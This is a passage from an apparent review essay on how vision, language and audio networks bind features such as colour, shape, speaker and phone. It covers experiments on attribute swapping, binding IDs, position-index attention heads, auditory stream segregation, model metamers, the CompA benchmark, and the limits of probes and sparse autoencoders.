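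Campbell and colleagues modelled their first test on Treisman and Gelade's search experiments. When the target was a green circle among red circles, all four models detected it perfectly with up to 50 distractors. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. People searching for a combination of colour and shape usually take longer in a crowded display but still find the target. Their accuracy also drops if they have to answer quickly, and this is the situation Campbell and colleagues compare the models to. They did not test people on the same displays, so the comparison relies on earlier experiments.

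The researchers also asked the models to count between one and twenty objects. Accuracy was very high for up to five objects and dropped sharply from six onwards. People can reliably judge about four to six objects at a glance, without counting. Image generators such as DALL-E 3 had a similar limit when the researchers asked for a particular number of animals or foods. The models that described pictures counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical.

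Campbell and colleagues attribute this pattern to interference between the objects' codes. But swapping attributes between identical objects changes nothing. A model that fails to track which objects it has already counted would show the same pattern, so the counting results are better evidence of trouble keeping objects separate than of trouble assigning colours to shapes.

Their scene-description task tests more directly whether models assign attributes to the right objects. The models had to list the colour and shape of every object in pictures of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 solid ones. The researchers counted the *feature triplets* in each picture, sets of three objects where one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. The models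 made more errors in pictures with more triplets, and also in pictures with more objects.

The score was the number of edits needed to turn a model's list into the correct one. The score also counts objects that the model left out or listed twice, so it overstates the number of swapped attributes. Still, the results fit the idea that shared features make objects harder to keep apart.

In the last experiment, the models were given three pairs of objects and had to pick which of the other two pairs had the same relations as the first, for instance the same shape but different colours. The pairs appeared either together in one picture or in three separate pictures. GPT-4V identified all the objects' features in 85% of cases when the pairs were together and 100% when they were separate, and its accuracy on the analogy rose from 91% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved every analogy either way.

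The explanation fits Gemini Ultra 1.5 less well. The model listed all the features correctly in both conditions but solved only 56% of the analogies with one picture and 60% with three, so mixed-up features were probably not its main problem.

Separate images also helped with Zhang and colleagues' grid puzzles, which Huang and colleagues identify as Raven matrices, a reasoning test made of abstract figures. But a separate image may also give each figure more patches, so some of the improvement could come from finer detail.

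### Interference between objects with shared features

Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors are a sign that a model codes colour and shape separately. If each combination had its own pattern, a green T and a green L would have nothing in common to cause interference. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model.

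Researchers showed the model single letters in four shapes and four colours, each at 81 positions, and averaged its vectors for each combination. In an ideal separable code, a green T is moderately similar to a green L or a red T and less similar to a red L. In an ideal conjunctive code, any two different combinations are equally dissimilar. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the separable pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

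This result does not rule out a code that multiplies attributes. Suppose the vectors for any two different colours have a similarity of 0.5, and so do the vectors for any two different shapes. If the code multiplies colour by shape, the similarities multiply too, so objects that share one attribute have a similarity of $1\times0.5=0.5$ and objects that share neither have $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The similarities have the same order as in a separable code, even though the multiplied code gives each combination its own pattern.

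The other finding is more direct evidence of interference. When the model searched for a target, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target, rather than to those that shared none. The patch tokens may therefore keep the objects separate while the language model reads from the wrong tokens.

### Binding identifiers in language models

Language models face the same problem without any pictures. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages in which, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob lives in Thailand's. To say which city Bob lives in, the model must connect Bob with Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt propose that it does so by adding matching labels, called *binding IDs*, to the tokens:

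$$\text{Alice}: f(\text{Alice})+b_E(0),\qquad \text{France}: f(\text{France})+b_A(0),$$

$$\text{Bob}: f(\text{Bob})+b_E(1),\qquad \text{Thailand}: f(\text{Thailand})+b_A(1).$$

The vector $f$ represents the name or country itself, and the $b$ vectors are labels that depend only on which pair the token belongs to. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

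To test this, they estimated the difference between the two country labels by averaging over many passages. They added it to the token for the first country and subtracted it from the token for the second, which should exchange their labels. The change reduced how often a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters gave the right country from at least 99% of the time to at most 3%. The model consistently chose the other country, whereas it should have guessed if the change had merely damaged the tokens. Exchanging the names' labels as well restored accuracy to at least 97%, and adding random vectors had almost no effect.

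The labels also encode more than the positions of the words. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position codes so that the names or countries appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families, although the model used a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

This method relies on each word having its own token. If a network added all four tokens together, the total would contain $b_E(0)+b_E(1)+b_A(0)+b_A(1)$ regardless of which name went with which country. Additive labels therefore cannot preserve the pairing in a summed vector, so CLIP would need another method to keep the pairing in the single vector for an image or caption.

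Later work suggests that labels are only part of the explanation. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine language models on ten binding tasks. An index based on position worked well for entities near the beginning or end of the text but became imprecise in the middle. Two other mechanisms with sharper signals made up for this.

### Indices for places in a picture

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for similar labels in Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. They showed it a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and the model had to describe the one left out. At the last word of the caption, the model's vectors first represented that object's position, most clearly in layers 19 and 20. Its colour and shape became clear only from about layer 23. The researchers concluded that the model locates the object and then uses its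 position to look up its features.

They tested this with pictures of two objects. Suppose A is on the left, B is on the right and the caption has already mentioned A, so the model should describe B next. In a second picture, the objects are swapped, so B is on the left. The researchers recorded the output of attention heads at the last word while the model processed the second picture, then inserted it while the model processed the first. If a head passes on B's features, the model should still describe B. If it passes on B's place, the model should describe the object on the left of the first picture, which is A. Heads in layers 18 to 21 had this second effect, and the researchers call them *position ID heads*. A similar experiment identified *feature retrieval heads*, mostly in layers 21 to 27, which pass on the features of the object at the chosen place.

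The researchers then tried to redirect the feature retrieval heads. They asked the model for the colour of a particular shape in a grid of four objects. Attention finds a patch by its key, so they computed the average difference $D$ between the keys at two places and used it to exchange the places' indices:

$$K_A'=K_A+D,\qquad K_B'=K_B-D.$$

If the heads find objects by place, a question about the object at A should now produce the colour of the object at B. This happened 93 to 99% of the time when the researchers changed the keys in layers 21 to 28, and far less often when they changed them only in earlier layers. Because $D$ is an average over many pictures, it does not encode any particular colour or shape, which supports the claim that the index does not depend on content. Unlike the labels Feng and Steinhardt found, the index depends on location, though in the picture rather than in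 the text.

The position indices were weaker when objects shared more features. To test whether this caused errors, the researchers replaced the layer-18 vector at the last word with an average taken from pictures that had the same target location but more varied objects.

| Grid | Varied colours and shapes | Shared colours and shapes | Shared, with vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
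| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so poor indices seem to cause a substantial share of the errors. But it also gave the model information about the correct place. In the larger grid the model still failed 30% of the time, either because the replacement was imperfect or because the model also has trouble retrieving the right features once it has the place. Assouel and colleagues leave open why shared features weaken the indices.

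The experiments in the first version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms* used only one model. A later version extends the analysis to seven vision-language models and describes three sets of heads. The additional set fits an earlier processing step that the first version had suggested, in which the model matches the objects mentioned in the caption to their places in the picture.

Language may also influence the vision network itself. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes a vision transformer that receives a question along with the picture. In its middle layers, representations of scenes that contained the object named in the question became separate from those of scenes that did not. CLIP's image network cannot adapt to the caption this way because it computes the image vector from the image alone.

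### Pointing to one object at a time

People avoid many binding errors by attending to objects one at a time. Some vision-language models do something similar by writing each object's coordinates before they answer. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point this way. As it wrote an object's coordinates, its attention in the middle layers concentrated on that object, although its training had rewarded only the text.

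The attention also helped determine what the model wrote. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model became more likely to write the other object's coordinates, and the effect was strongest in layer 19. If the replacement moved attention to a later object in the sequence, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between. If it moved attention back to an earlier object, the model did not recount the objects that followed, so it seems to keep some record of its progress.

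To see whether pointing reduces errors, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same tasks. One answered directly, and the other first listed each object's coordinates, shape and colour. In the search task, the training pictures contained at most one target, and both versions became almost perfect on such pictures. They were then tested on pictures with several targets, which should be easier. Only the pointing version remained accurate, which suggests that the other had learned some regularity of the training pictures instead of how to find the target.

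In the counting task, the researchers trained both versions on at most ten objects and tested them on 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% for the larger numbers, while the pointing version still counted well. This is weaker evidence about binding, because the direct version never had to give an answer above ten in training. On photographs, pointing also helped with larger numbers, but both versions had trouble even with numbers they had practised.

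Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed similar trends. All of these are relatively small open models, so we can infer little from the results about how often the largest models of 2026 swap attributes. The pointing versions also learned from much more detailed answers, which gave the location, colour and shape of every object, so the comparison with direct answers does not isolate the benefit of attending to objects one by one.

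Describing objects in sequence is evidently not enough, because Campbell and colleagues also told their models to describe each object before counting or searching, and the models still made errors in crowded pictures. Coordinates may help because they tie each description to a place, but the two studies used different models, and only Haputhanthri and colleagues trained theirs for the task. They generated the training answers automatically from artificial scenes, where the position and attributes of every object are known. They doubt that this would work for a broad range of tasks and suggest finding a way to train models to point without step-by-step examples.

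## Sounds: features, sources and streams

Two cars side by side in a photograph occupy different patches, so a network can use location to keep track of which colour belongs to which car. Two people talking at once are harder to separate. *The origins of music in auditory scene analysis* explains that the waves from every source in a room, together with their echoes, add up in the air and reach the ear as one complex wave. The inner ear sorts this wave by frequency rather than by the location of the sources, and most sounds cover a wide range of frequencies, so they overlap. The brain has to work out where each sound came from, using clues such as differences in timing and intensity between the two ears.

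Many audio networks start from a *spectrogram*, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. To make one, a program cuts a recording into short overlapping slices and calculates how much energy each slice has at each frequency. Engineers can feed this grid to the same kinds of network that process images, but a single cell can contain energy from several sources, whereas nearly every pixel in an image shows just one thing because opaque objects hide whatever is behind them.

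For example, a musical note usually consists of a fundamental frequency and its multiples, called *harmonics*. A note at 200 cycles per second (hertz) has components at 200, 400, 600, 800, 1000 and 1200 hertz, and a note at 300 has components at 300, 600, 900 and 1200. Both notes contribute at 600 and 1200. If their components at 600 have strengths $a$ and $b$, and one wave lags the other by an angle $\varphi$, the combined strength is

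$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2ab\cos\varphi}.$$

Two components of strength 1 can therefore add up to anything from 2 (when the waves line up) to 0 (when they cancel), so the strength in that cell alone is not enough to determine how much each note contributed.

### Grouping sounds into streams

Colin Cherry introduced this difficulty in the 1950s as the *cocktail party problem*, and the psychologist Albert Bregman later named the general task *auditory scene analysis*. According to *Predictability effects in auditory scene analysis*, a listener has to break the mixture into meaningful units called *streams*. *Computational Models of Auditory Scene Analysis* summarises the two stages Bregman proposed. First, several simple grouping rules, based on the Gestalt principles, work in parallel. Their groupings then compete, and the listener hears the winning one.

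A stream can contain sounds from more than one source. People can hear a melody played by an orchestra as a single stream, so the "whole" in hearing can be either one source or a pattern that several sources produce together.

Some grouping rules apply to sounds that occur at the same time. One of the strongest cues is *common onset*. When a piano hammer hits a string, the knock and the string's vibration have very different frequencies, but *Auditory scene analysis in music* notes that listeners hear one event because the two begin within a few tens of milliseconds of each other. Another cue is *harmonicity*, whether the components are multiples of one fundamental. In the example above, 400 hertz is a multiple of only the lower note's fundamental and 900 of only the higher one's, but 600 is a multiple of both.

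Other rules group sounds over time. *A comparison of several computational auditory scene analysis (CASA) techniques* lists similarity, closeness in frequency and rate of repetition among the influences on this grouping. Continuity can also help with the ambiguous component at 600 hertz. If the lower note starts first and the energy at 600 hertz changes suddenly when the higher note begins, the listener can attribute the earlier energy to the lower note and the change to the higher one.

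A network can learn grouping cues from recordings. In *A Gestalt inference model for auditory scene segregation*, Chakrabarty and Elhilali (2019) trained a network on speech, music and natural sounds. It developed local and longer-range features that resembled the cues for simultaneous and sequential grouping.

### Features that rise and fall together

Grouping frequencies still leaves the question of how a listener knows which pitch goes with which location. The *temporal coherence* account answers that features of one source become stronger and weaker together. Suppose a high voice on the left speaks in the first, third and fourth of five moments, and a low voice on the right speaks in the second, third and fifth. The activity for each feature over time is then

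$$\text{high}=\text{left}=(1,0,1,1,0),\qquad \text{low}=\text{right}=(0,1,1,0,1).$$

In the third moment all four features are present, so a list of them would not show which pitch came from which side. Over the five moments, though, "high" comes and goes with "left", and "low" with "right". Matching features by their timing would fail if the two voices always spoke and paused together.

*Segregation of complex acoustic scenes based on temporal coherence* describes a model with two stages. Separate groups of neurons first compute features such as pitch, timbre and loudness, then a second stage compares how the groups' activity varies over time. The model resembles von der Malsburg's proposal that neurons coding one object fire in synchrony, but here the common rhythm comes from the sound rather than from the brain.

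*Temporal coherence structure rapidly shapes neuronal interactions* proposes that when a listener attends to one feature of a voice, such as its location, the brain strengthens the features that vary with it and suppresses the others. The listener would then pick up the voice's pitch and timbre without attending to them separately.

Experiments with simple tones support the idea that timing matters. *Binding the Acoustic Features of an Auditory Source through Temporal Coherence* reports that people hear two synchronous sequences of tones as one stream, whether the tones are three semitones or more than an octave apart. If the tones alternate and are far apart in frequency, people tend to hear two streams. But in ferrets, synchronous and alternating tones activate similarly separated parts of the auditory cortex, so the distance between active neurons cannot explain the difference. *Evidence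 for temporal-coherence-based segregation of complex auditory scenes* reports signs of grouping by timing in newborns, which suggests that it requires little experience of sounds outside the womb.

These experiments show that timing affects grouping, but showing that it also binds attributes requires an effect on a feature that played no part in the grouping. *Integration of Visual Information in Auditory Cortex Promotes Auditory Scene Analysis* describes such a test, in which a light brightened and dimmed in time with the loudness of one of two sound streams. The streams also contained brief changes in timbre, and neither the light nor the loudness signalled when they would occur. People still detected the timbre changes better in the stream whose loudness matched the light.

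### A tone heard in the wrong ear

Listeners can also combine attributes wrongly. In 1973, the psychologist Diana Deutsch discovered an illusion that she describes on UC San Diego's *Octave Illusion* page. Two tones an octave apart play through headphones, one in each ear, and swap ears four times a second. Each ear receives alternating high and low tones, and both tones are always present, but many people hear a single tone that jumps from ear to ear, high on one side and low on the other. When they turn the headphones around, the high tone often stays on the same side.

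Deutsch suggests that one mechanism determines the pitch people hear and another determines the location. A listener might hear only the pitches that arrive at the right ear but always place the tone in the ear that receives the *higher* frequency. When the high tone is on the right, this listener correctly hears a high tone on the right. When the tones swap, the listener hears the low tone from the right ear but places it on the left, where the high tone is. This is an illusory conjunction because the listener combines the pitch of one tone with the location of the other.

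The octave illusion persists however long and carefully people listen, unlike most illusory conjunctions with coloured letters. It is a rather special case, though, because the two tones have closely related frequencies and never stop. Other researchers have disputed Deutsch's explanation, and the errors may arise from how people group the tones rather than from separate mechanisms for pitch and location. Under either explanation, location is not a reliable label for joining a sound's other attributes, because the brain has to compute location too and can attach it to the wrong pitch.

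### Speaker and content in speech models

There is less evidence about how artificial networks represent sounds than about how they represent images, and much of it comes from recordings of one voice at a time. The most detailed results concern the speaker's identity and the speech sound, or *phone*, being produced.

In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023), Liu, Tang and Goldwater studied networks trained to predict the next fraction of a second of unlabelled English recordings. They expected the networks to represent speaker and phone separately because any speaker can produce any phone. They averaged the activations for each of 40 speakers over all phones, and for each of 39 phones over all speakers. They then found the directions along which each set of averages varied most.

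In the largest network, the top 20 speaker directions had an average similarity of 0.13 to their closest phone directions, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical. Chance alone would give a similarly low value, because most directions in a space of 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If a random direction were compared with 39 others, the closest would have a similarity of about 0.11.

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when they remove the speaker directions. For an activation vector $z$ and a speaker direction $v$ of length one, they computed

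$$z'=z-(z\cdot v)\,v,$$

which leaves nothing along $v$. After they did this for all 40 speaker directions, a linear probe's error in naming the speaker rose from 0.45% to 82.3%, while its error in naming the phone hardly changed, from 25.2% to 25.4%. The network also became slightly better at matching the same sequence of sounds across different speakers, with errors falling from 4.11% to 3.77%. So the speaker information that linear probes use is largely separate from the phone information. Some of it remains, however, since the probe still named the right speaker 17.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

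As with colour and shape, the averages for speaker and phone could be perpendicular even if the network used a joint code. The researchers therefore also averaged the activations for every combination of speaker and phone, which keeps any interaction between the two. Of the 13 directions along which these averages varied most, ten matched only phone directions, one matched only a speaker direction and two matched both. If the network had a strong pattern for each combination, some of these directions would probably match neither. The code therefore seems mostly separable, though weaker interactions could lie in the remaining directions.

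If Alice says "ba" while Bob says "so", the sum of their separable codes would not show who said what, just as the sum for two coloured shapes does not show which shape has which colour. Liu and colleagues did not test overlapping voices, so it is unknown whether these networks mix up who said what.

How separately a network represents these attributes may depend on how independently they occur in speech. In tonal languages such as Mandarin, a syllable's pitch pattern, or tone, changes its meaning, and some tones occur more often with certain phones. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) found that the subspaces for phone and tone were closer to perpendicular in languages where the two are more independent. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation, although the comparison covers only three languages.

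Speech models also have to preserve the order of sounds. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports that one activation vector encodes neighbouring phones in different subspaces, depending on their position. If $p$ and $n$ are the codes for the previous and next phone, the two orders of "a" and "s" give

$$p(\text{a})+n(\text{s})\neq p(\text{s})+n(\text{a}).$$

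A sum can thus preserve order if each position has its own code. The same method might represent two speakers separately, but the network would first have to identify which sounds came from which speaker.

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to study what audio networks represent. They rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few learned entries. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained them on every encoder layer of Whisper, a speech recogniser, and HuBERT, a self-supervised speech model. Some entries responded to particular events, such as laughter, whispering or background noise. More than half of the entries were consistent when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, but a substantial share were not. Erasing a concept required removing 19 to 27% of the entries, so a concept such as laughter does not correspond to a single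 entry.

Changing the strength of the entries affects Whisper's output. Aparin and colleagues used this to cut its false detections of speech by 70%, with hardly any loss of accuracy on real speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) uses similar tools on the same kind of error. For networks that compress audio, *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relates the entries to pitch, loudness and timbre. These findings all concern which features are present, and these may not identify the source. An entry for laughter, for example, could be active whether Alice or Bob was laughing.

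### Following one voice among several

Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026), in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, trained networks to recognize the words of one voice among overlapping voices in binaural sound. Each network first received a sample of the target voice alone, then a two-second mixture in which the same person said something else, and had to identify the word this person said in the middle of the mixture.

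The networks selected the voice by turning some units up and others down. If unit $k$ had an average response $c_k$ to the sample and a response $h_k$ to the mixture, the network replaced $h_k$ with

$$g(c_k)\,h_k,$$

where $g$ is an S-shaped function that is larger for stronger responses to the sample. A unit that had responded strongly to the target's pitch or location therefore had more influence when the mixture played. Each processing stage had one such function, with three numbers that the network adjusted during training.

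Although trained only to recognise words, the networks made mistakes similar to those of human listeners. Both sometimes reported a word from the wrong voice, more often when the two speakers were of the same sex. For both, whispering made little difference when one person spoke alone, but made it much harder to follow one whisper among others. Whispered speech lacks harmonics, so this result fits the idea that harmonicity helps to separate voices.

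Both people and networks also benefited when the voices came from different directions, even if the difference was an illusion. When two loudspeakers play the same sound, one slightly after the other, people hear it as coming from the first. Researchers can therefore make an interfering voice seem to move away from the target by playing an extra copy of it slightly earlier from another loudspeaker, while the original still plays from the target's loudspeaker. Adding the copy makes the target easier to understand, so listeners must be selecting by where the voice seems to be. The networks also predicted that separating voices horizontally helps more than separating them vertically, and Griffith and colleagues confirmed this with new experiments on people.

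Turning up the right units is similar to Roelfsema's proposal that neurons for an attended object fire faster. The method works only if the units that carry the words also depend on the speaker or location. If a layer had entirely separate units for speakers and words, turning up the units for Alice would leave the units for her word and Bob's word equally active. Many units in the early stages of these networks responded selectively to location or speaker, while selectivity for words became stronger later. The networks could therefore favour one voice's sounds before assembling them into words.

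Results from altered networks are consistent with this reasoning. Networks that could adjust their units only at a late stage matched human performance far less well than the main networks, and did not benefit from separating the voices. Networks that could adjust them only at the beginning came closer, but still did worse than the main ones. In the main networks, activity resembled the target voice more than the other voice only in later stages. Brain recordings show the same pattern in people.

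Griffith and colleagues also tried a network that received the sample as an extra input, with no built-in way to turn units up or down. It matched people less well, though they think a larger network with more training might learn to do the same. The task requires reporting only one voice, so a network can succeed by suppressing the other, without representing who said what for both.

### Sounds and images that only a network recognises

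A network that names a spoken word correctly may rely on different properties of the sound than people do. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), using *metamers*. The term originally referred to physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A *model metamer* is a stimulus that differs from a natural sound or image but produces almost the same activations at some stage of a network.

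To make one, the researchers first recorded the activations $h(x)$ that a natural sound or image $x$ produced at the chosen stage. They then started with random noise $x'$ and repeatedly adjusted it to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert},$$

while leaving the network unchanged. If two stimuli produce the same activations at one stage, all later stages receive the same input and the network gives the same answer. Earlier activations can still differ. For instance, a stage that adds two numbers gives 4 for both (3, 1) and (0, 4), and nothing after it can recover the difference.

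The match was never exact, so the researchers kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. Its activations had to match the original's far more closely, by three measures, than the activations of two randomly chosen natural stimuli matched each other. The network also had to put the metamer and the original in the same category.

People then tried to recognise the metamers. For images, they chose among 16 kinds of object. For sounds, they typed the word they heard in the middle of a two-second clip, choosing from 793 words. The first experiments used ten image networks and two speech networks, with about 20 people in each.

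Metamers from the early stages closely resembled the originals, and people could recognise them. People's accuracy fell for metamers from later stages, and was close to chance for image metamers from the last stages, even though the networks still recognised them. Many metamers from late stages looked or sounded like noise. Image networks trained without labels gave similar results. Networks trained on stylised photographs did too, so the tendency to rely on texture rather than shape does not explain the result.

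People recognised more metamers from networks that had undergone *adversarial training*. In this method, a program looks for small changes to each training example that make the network give a wrong answer, and the network learns to answer correctly despite them. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. For speech, changing the representation that imitates the output of the inner ear helped more than changing the sound wave. Even then, people recognised late metamers less well than natural sounds and images.

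Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks, which generally failed to recognise those made from the late stages of standard image networks. How well people recognised a set of metamers correlated closely with how well the other networks did. Each network therefore seems to ignore some differences that people and other networks do not, and the task cannot require it to ignore all of them.

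People might have individual quirks of this kind too, but nobody can make metamers for a human brain in the same way, because the method requires access to every activation. *MAME* describes a newer method for vision that uses people's responses to guide the search. Feather and colleagues argue that such quirks are avoidable, since changes to a network's training or design reduced them. That finding makes it less likely that every recognition system has them, but it does not show how many quirks people have.

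The experiments are strong evidence that late activations in these networks do not preserve what people need to recognise a word or object. They are weaker evidence about whether the networks represent wholes. If a network recognised the same parts as people but ignored their arrangement, we might expect its metamers to contain familiar parts in the wrong places. Many of the late metamers instead looked like noise, with no recognisable parts. A network could also be very sensitive to how patterns are arranged and still have such metamers, if those patterns mean nothing to people.

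Passing the test would not show that a network binds features either. Feather and colleagues point out that a system that copied its input would pass, because its metamers would be identical to the originals. The speech experiments also used clean recordings and required only one word as the answer, so they did not test whether a network can keep two sources apart.

### Which sound came first, and what made it

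Captions provide a more direct test of how networks combine sounds. CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, matches captions to recordings instead of pictures. *CompA* (Ghosh, Seth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models confuse the order or attributes of sounds, much as CLIP confuses which colour belongs to which object.

Each item in the benchmark has at least two captioned recordings of the same two kinds of event. Most of the captions in an item contain the same words in a different order. The order test has 400 items with natural recordings that differ, for example, in which event comes first. The attribute test has 200 items with artificial recordings in which the sounds swap attributes. In one item, the first recording combines a "static hiss" with "random notes" from a synthesiser, and the second combines "static notes" with a "random hiss".

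A model can earn credit for choosing the right caption for every recording in an item, the right recording for every caption, or both. For an item with two recordings, a model that gave random scores would succeed at each task a quarter of the time. It would succeed at both only when the two correct pairs scored higher than the two wrong ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings of the four scores, or 16.7%.

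| | Order: captions | Order: recordings | Order: both | Attributes: captions | Attributes: recordings | Attributes: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6% | 91.2% | 87.4% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.8% |
| Random guessing | 19.7% | 19.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Original CLAP | 22.8% | 8.4% | 4.7% | 33.3% | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| CLAP trained by Ghosh and colleagues | 33.8% | 15.8% | 11.5% | 42.4% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
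| CompA-CLAP | 40.7% | 35.6% | 33.9% | 44.3% | 22.5% | 15.1% |

Because a quarter of the items in the order test have three recordings, the chance of guessing both tasks correctly on this test should be closer to 13% than to the 16.7% in the table.

CLAP can score below chance without preferring the wrong answers. Suppose one recording has a similarity of 0.50 to its own caption and 0.48 to the other, while the second recording has a similarity of 0.31 to its own caption and 0.30 to the other. The model picks the right caption for both recordings. But the second caption is more similar to the first recording (0.48) than to its own (0.31), so the model picks the wrong recording for it. General differences between the recordings, such as background noise, can outweigh a small signal about how the events fit together.

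As with CLIP, ordinary training does little to strengthen this signal. Ghosh and colleagues found that most recordings in two common test sets contain only one event, and that CLAP finds the right match only three or four percentage points less often when the words of the captions are shuffled. They therefore trained CompA-CLAP with wrong captions that swapped the order or attributes of events, and with about 251,000 artificial recordings made by joining or overlaying single sounds.

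The extra training raised the share of order items on which the model got both tasks right from 11.5% to 33.9%. On attribute items, the share rose by 0.4 points, which is less than one item out of 200. The model may need a different kind of training to learn which attribute goes with which sound. But the recordings could also explain the difference, since the order test used natural sounds and the attribute test used artificial ones. CompA-CLAP also did worse when the two events sounded alike, as with two human sounds.

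These models date from 2023 and compare single vectors, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the audio-language models of 2026 would do. Each item also has only two events, so even a model that scored well by identifying which of two sounds was the hiss might fail to track who said what in a crowded room.

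## What interpretability methods can show

Researchers can study what a network represents by training a probe on its activations, comparing its activations for different stimuli, decomposing them with a sparse autoencoder, or altering them and seeing how the output changes. These methods rest on different assumptions, so one can suggest that a network binds colour to shape while another suggests that it doesn't.

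### How much of the work the probe does

A linear probe can find information, such as an object's colour, only if it lies along a direction in the space of activations. If the probe succeeds on new images, a later layer could read the same information with a weighted sum, but this doesn't show that any layer does. Success also doesn't show that colour has a code of its own, because a linear probe for colour also works on a code made entirely of combinations of features. If the probe fails, the information may be absent or may lie in products of activations.

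A quadratic probe can find such products, but it may create the relation it detects. Suppose each patch token records only the patch's colour, (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue. Multiplying two tokens entry by entry and adding up the results gives 1 if the colours match and 0 if they differ. The probe can therefore detect perfectly whether two patches have the same colour, even though the network has never compared them. A probe for whether two patches belong to the same object could likewise work partly by comparing colours, textures and positions that each token records separately. Li and colleagues assume that a token is the sum of a part that describes the patch and a part that indicates which other patches belong with it, but the accuracy of their probe doesn't test this assumption.

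The problem gets worse as the probe gets more powerful. In the extreme case, a deep network trained as a probe on raw pixels would probably do well at naming the colour of each shape, but this wouldn't show that pixels bind colour to shape, because the probe would be doing the binding. Even a quadratic probe on a vector of 768 numbers can use 295,296 different products of pairs, so it can fit almost any labels for fewer pictures than that. Testing the probe on new pictures would reveal whether it had memorised the labels, but not whether it had learned a general way to bind.

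One control is to run the same probe on the pixels, on an early layer and on an untrained copy of the network. Only the improvement over these scores can be due to what the network has learned. These baseline scores can be high, as they were for whole-object probes on an untrained copy of CLIP.

Another control uses arbitrary labels. The experimenter might label red squares and blue triangles "yes" and red triangles and blue squares "no", then train the probe on those labels. If the probe learns them as easily as real ones, its accuracy reflects its own flexibility more than how the network represents the pictures. Test pictures should also come in pairs that contain the same number of each feature and differ only in how the features combine, so that counting features cannot help the probe.

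Limiting the size of the probe also helps, but it conflicts with the aim of Huang and colleagues, who want to know how much binding information a vector contains. A better probe always gives a better estimate of that. Measuring how much of the binding the network has already done needs a weak probe instead. The two amounts can be very different for the same vector.

### What similarities can reveal

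Similarity analysis compares the activations for many pairs of stimuli and looks for a code that would produce the same pattern of similarities. It doesn't train a readout, which could do the binding itself. But it assumes that the chosen measure preserves the differences between possible codes, and the order of the similarities often doesn't. For example, a separable code and a code that multiplies attributes can both make a red square more similar to a red circle than to a blue circle.

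Exact distances are more informative. Treat the activations for a red square, red circle, blue circle and blue square as the four corners of a quadrilateral, in that order, so that neighbouring corners share an attribute. In an additive code, the shape is a parallelogram. For any four points, if the sides have lengths $s_1$ to $s_4$ and the diagonals $p$ and $q$,

$$s_1^2+s_2^2+s_3^2+s_4^2-p^2-q^2=\lVert h(\text{red, square})+h(\text{blue, circle})-h(\text{red, circle})-h(\text{blue, square})\rVert^2.$$

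When object codes add, the right-hand side is the size of the interaction that distinguishes the two swapped scenes. Suppose the activations have length one, and their similarity is 0.5 for objects that share one attribute and 0.25 for objects that share none, as in a multiplied code. The squared distance is 2 minus twice the similarity, which is 1 for each of the four sides and 1.5 for each of the two diagonals. The difference is 4 − 3 = 1, so there is an interaction, which can't be seen from the order of the similarities alone.

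Random noise also makes the difference positive, so brain researchers in particular would need repeated measurements. Rotating all the activations together leaves the distances unchanged, so distances don't show which directions later layers read.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To use a probe, the experimenter has to decide in advance which feature to look for, such as red. A sparse autoencoder instead searches for directions that recur across many activations, and the experimenter works out afterwards what each one responds to. The method relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, that an activation is the sum of a few directions, each standing for a feature. There may be far more features than numbers in the activation vector, as long as only a few features are present at a time.

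The autoencoder approximates an activation $x$ as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, the directions $d_i$ are the entries of the learned dictionary, and $z_i$ is how strongly entry $i$ is active, which is never negative. A simple encoder network computes the strengths from $x$. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise

$$\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

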